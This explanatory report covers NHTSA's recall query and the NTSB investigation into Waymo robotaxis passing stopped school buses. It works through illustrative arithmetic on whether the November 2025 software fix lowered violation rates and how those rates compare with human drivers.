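NHTSA had asked about remote assistance before the January incident. In its letter of 3 December, it requested the criteria the car or an agent uses to decide whether the car may pass a stopped bus.

### NHTSA's new query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the November 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the agency opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

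Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, the failure rate may have fallen, because the period after the fix was longer. About nine weeks passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the fix's rollout, and about 35 school weeks between then and the opening of the query. Suppose 20 incidents happened before the fix and 25 after it. If the 25 were spread over the whole 35 weeks, the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.7, a drop of about two-thirds. But if they all happened by late March, in about 14 school weeks, the rate was still 1.8 and the fix had hardly helped. NHTSA's count may also include incidents from before the faulty release, and people may have reported more incidents after the first investigation became news.

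NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate and has not published the causes of the later incidents. If it finds the fix inadequate, it could demand a new or wider recall. The NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months from its start in January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The NTSB can issue recommendations but cannot order a recall.

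### No citations since March

In response to the query, Waymo said that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. The last violation in press reports happened on 25 March and became part of the NTSB's investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The query opened about 32 weeks later, but only about 21 of those were school weeks, because the summer break took up about 11.

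How much those 21 weeks prove depends on how many encounters there were and who was recording them. Waymo said in January that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States. At 4,000 a week, there would have been 84,000 over the 21 weeks. If every failure led to a citation, the absence of citations would put the failure rate below 1 in 28,000.

Most failures outside Austin probably don't lead to a citation. Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the reports come mainly from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta they depend on someone catching the car in the act. Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. According to mileage figures from Waymo, Austin accounted for 10.7 million of the company's 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025, or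 about 6 per cent. If the city had the same share of school-bus encounters, its buses would have met Waymo's cars about 5,300 times in the 21 weeks. With no failures, the upper bound is then only about 1 in 1,800. (Austin's share has probably grown, because Waymo has expanded there.)

Comparing Austin with its own past gives stronger evidence and doesn't require knowing the number of encounters. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, 21 school weeks would have produced about 31. There were none, which puts the upper bound on the new rate at one every seven weeks, about a tenth of the old rate. The cars have probably improved a great deal in Austin, if Waymo's statement is complete and neither weekly encounters nor the chance of a citation has dropped much.

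That improvement can't all come from the November fix, because violations continued for four months after it. Later changes to the software or to remote assistance are a more likely explanation, but Waymo has not said publicly which change made the difference. Its cars may also be meeting fewer buses. Koopman suggested that Waymo could use bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from buses, though as far as he knew in January, the company had not done so. Waymo could settle much of this by publishing, for each software version, the failures its own monitoring finds, whether or not they led to a citation.

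### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has also said that its cars do better around school buses than people do. He first claimed this for the November updates, in a statement quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), and repeated it in January, after further violations. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing doesn't give those rates.

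Outside estimates suggest the opposite. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion piece in School Transportation News, compared Waymo's 25 violations with its fleet of just over 100 cars in Austin. That is one violation for every four Waymo cars, against one for every 263 ordinary vehicles, so Waymo's rate per vehicle was about 65 times as high. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car and so probably meets more buses. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, but he gave no calculation.

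The fair measure is violations per encounter, but the number of human encounters is unknown. Peña said that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. Ten thousand violations would be a failure rate of 1 in 500 if there were 5 million encounters, or 1 in 5,000 if there were 50 million. A robotaxi that failed once in 2,000 encounters would therefore have either a quarter of the human failure rate or two and a half times that rate.

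The January incident provides only limited evidence of how human drivers behave. Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. Four of those passed while the Waymo car was still waiting. The NTSB's account doesn't include the number of drivers who stopped and stayed stopped, so we can't calculate a human failure rate even for this one bus.

To check whether the repair worked, Waymo's failure rate after the repair has to be compared with its own earlier rate, not with that of human drivers. If human drivers fail once in 500 encounters and Waymo's fleet failed once in 2,000 before the repair, the fleet would still do better than human drivers even if the repair did nothing. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply the missing denominator for Waymo's failure rate. Waymo has said publicly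 only that its fleet has thousands of such encounters a week.
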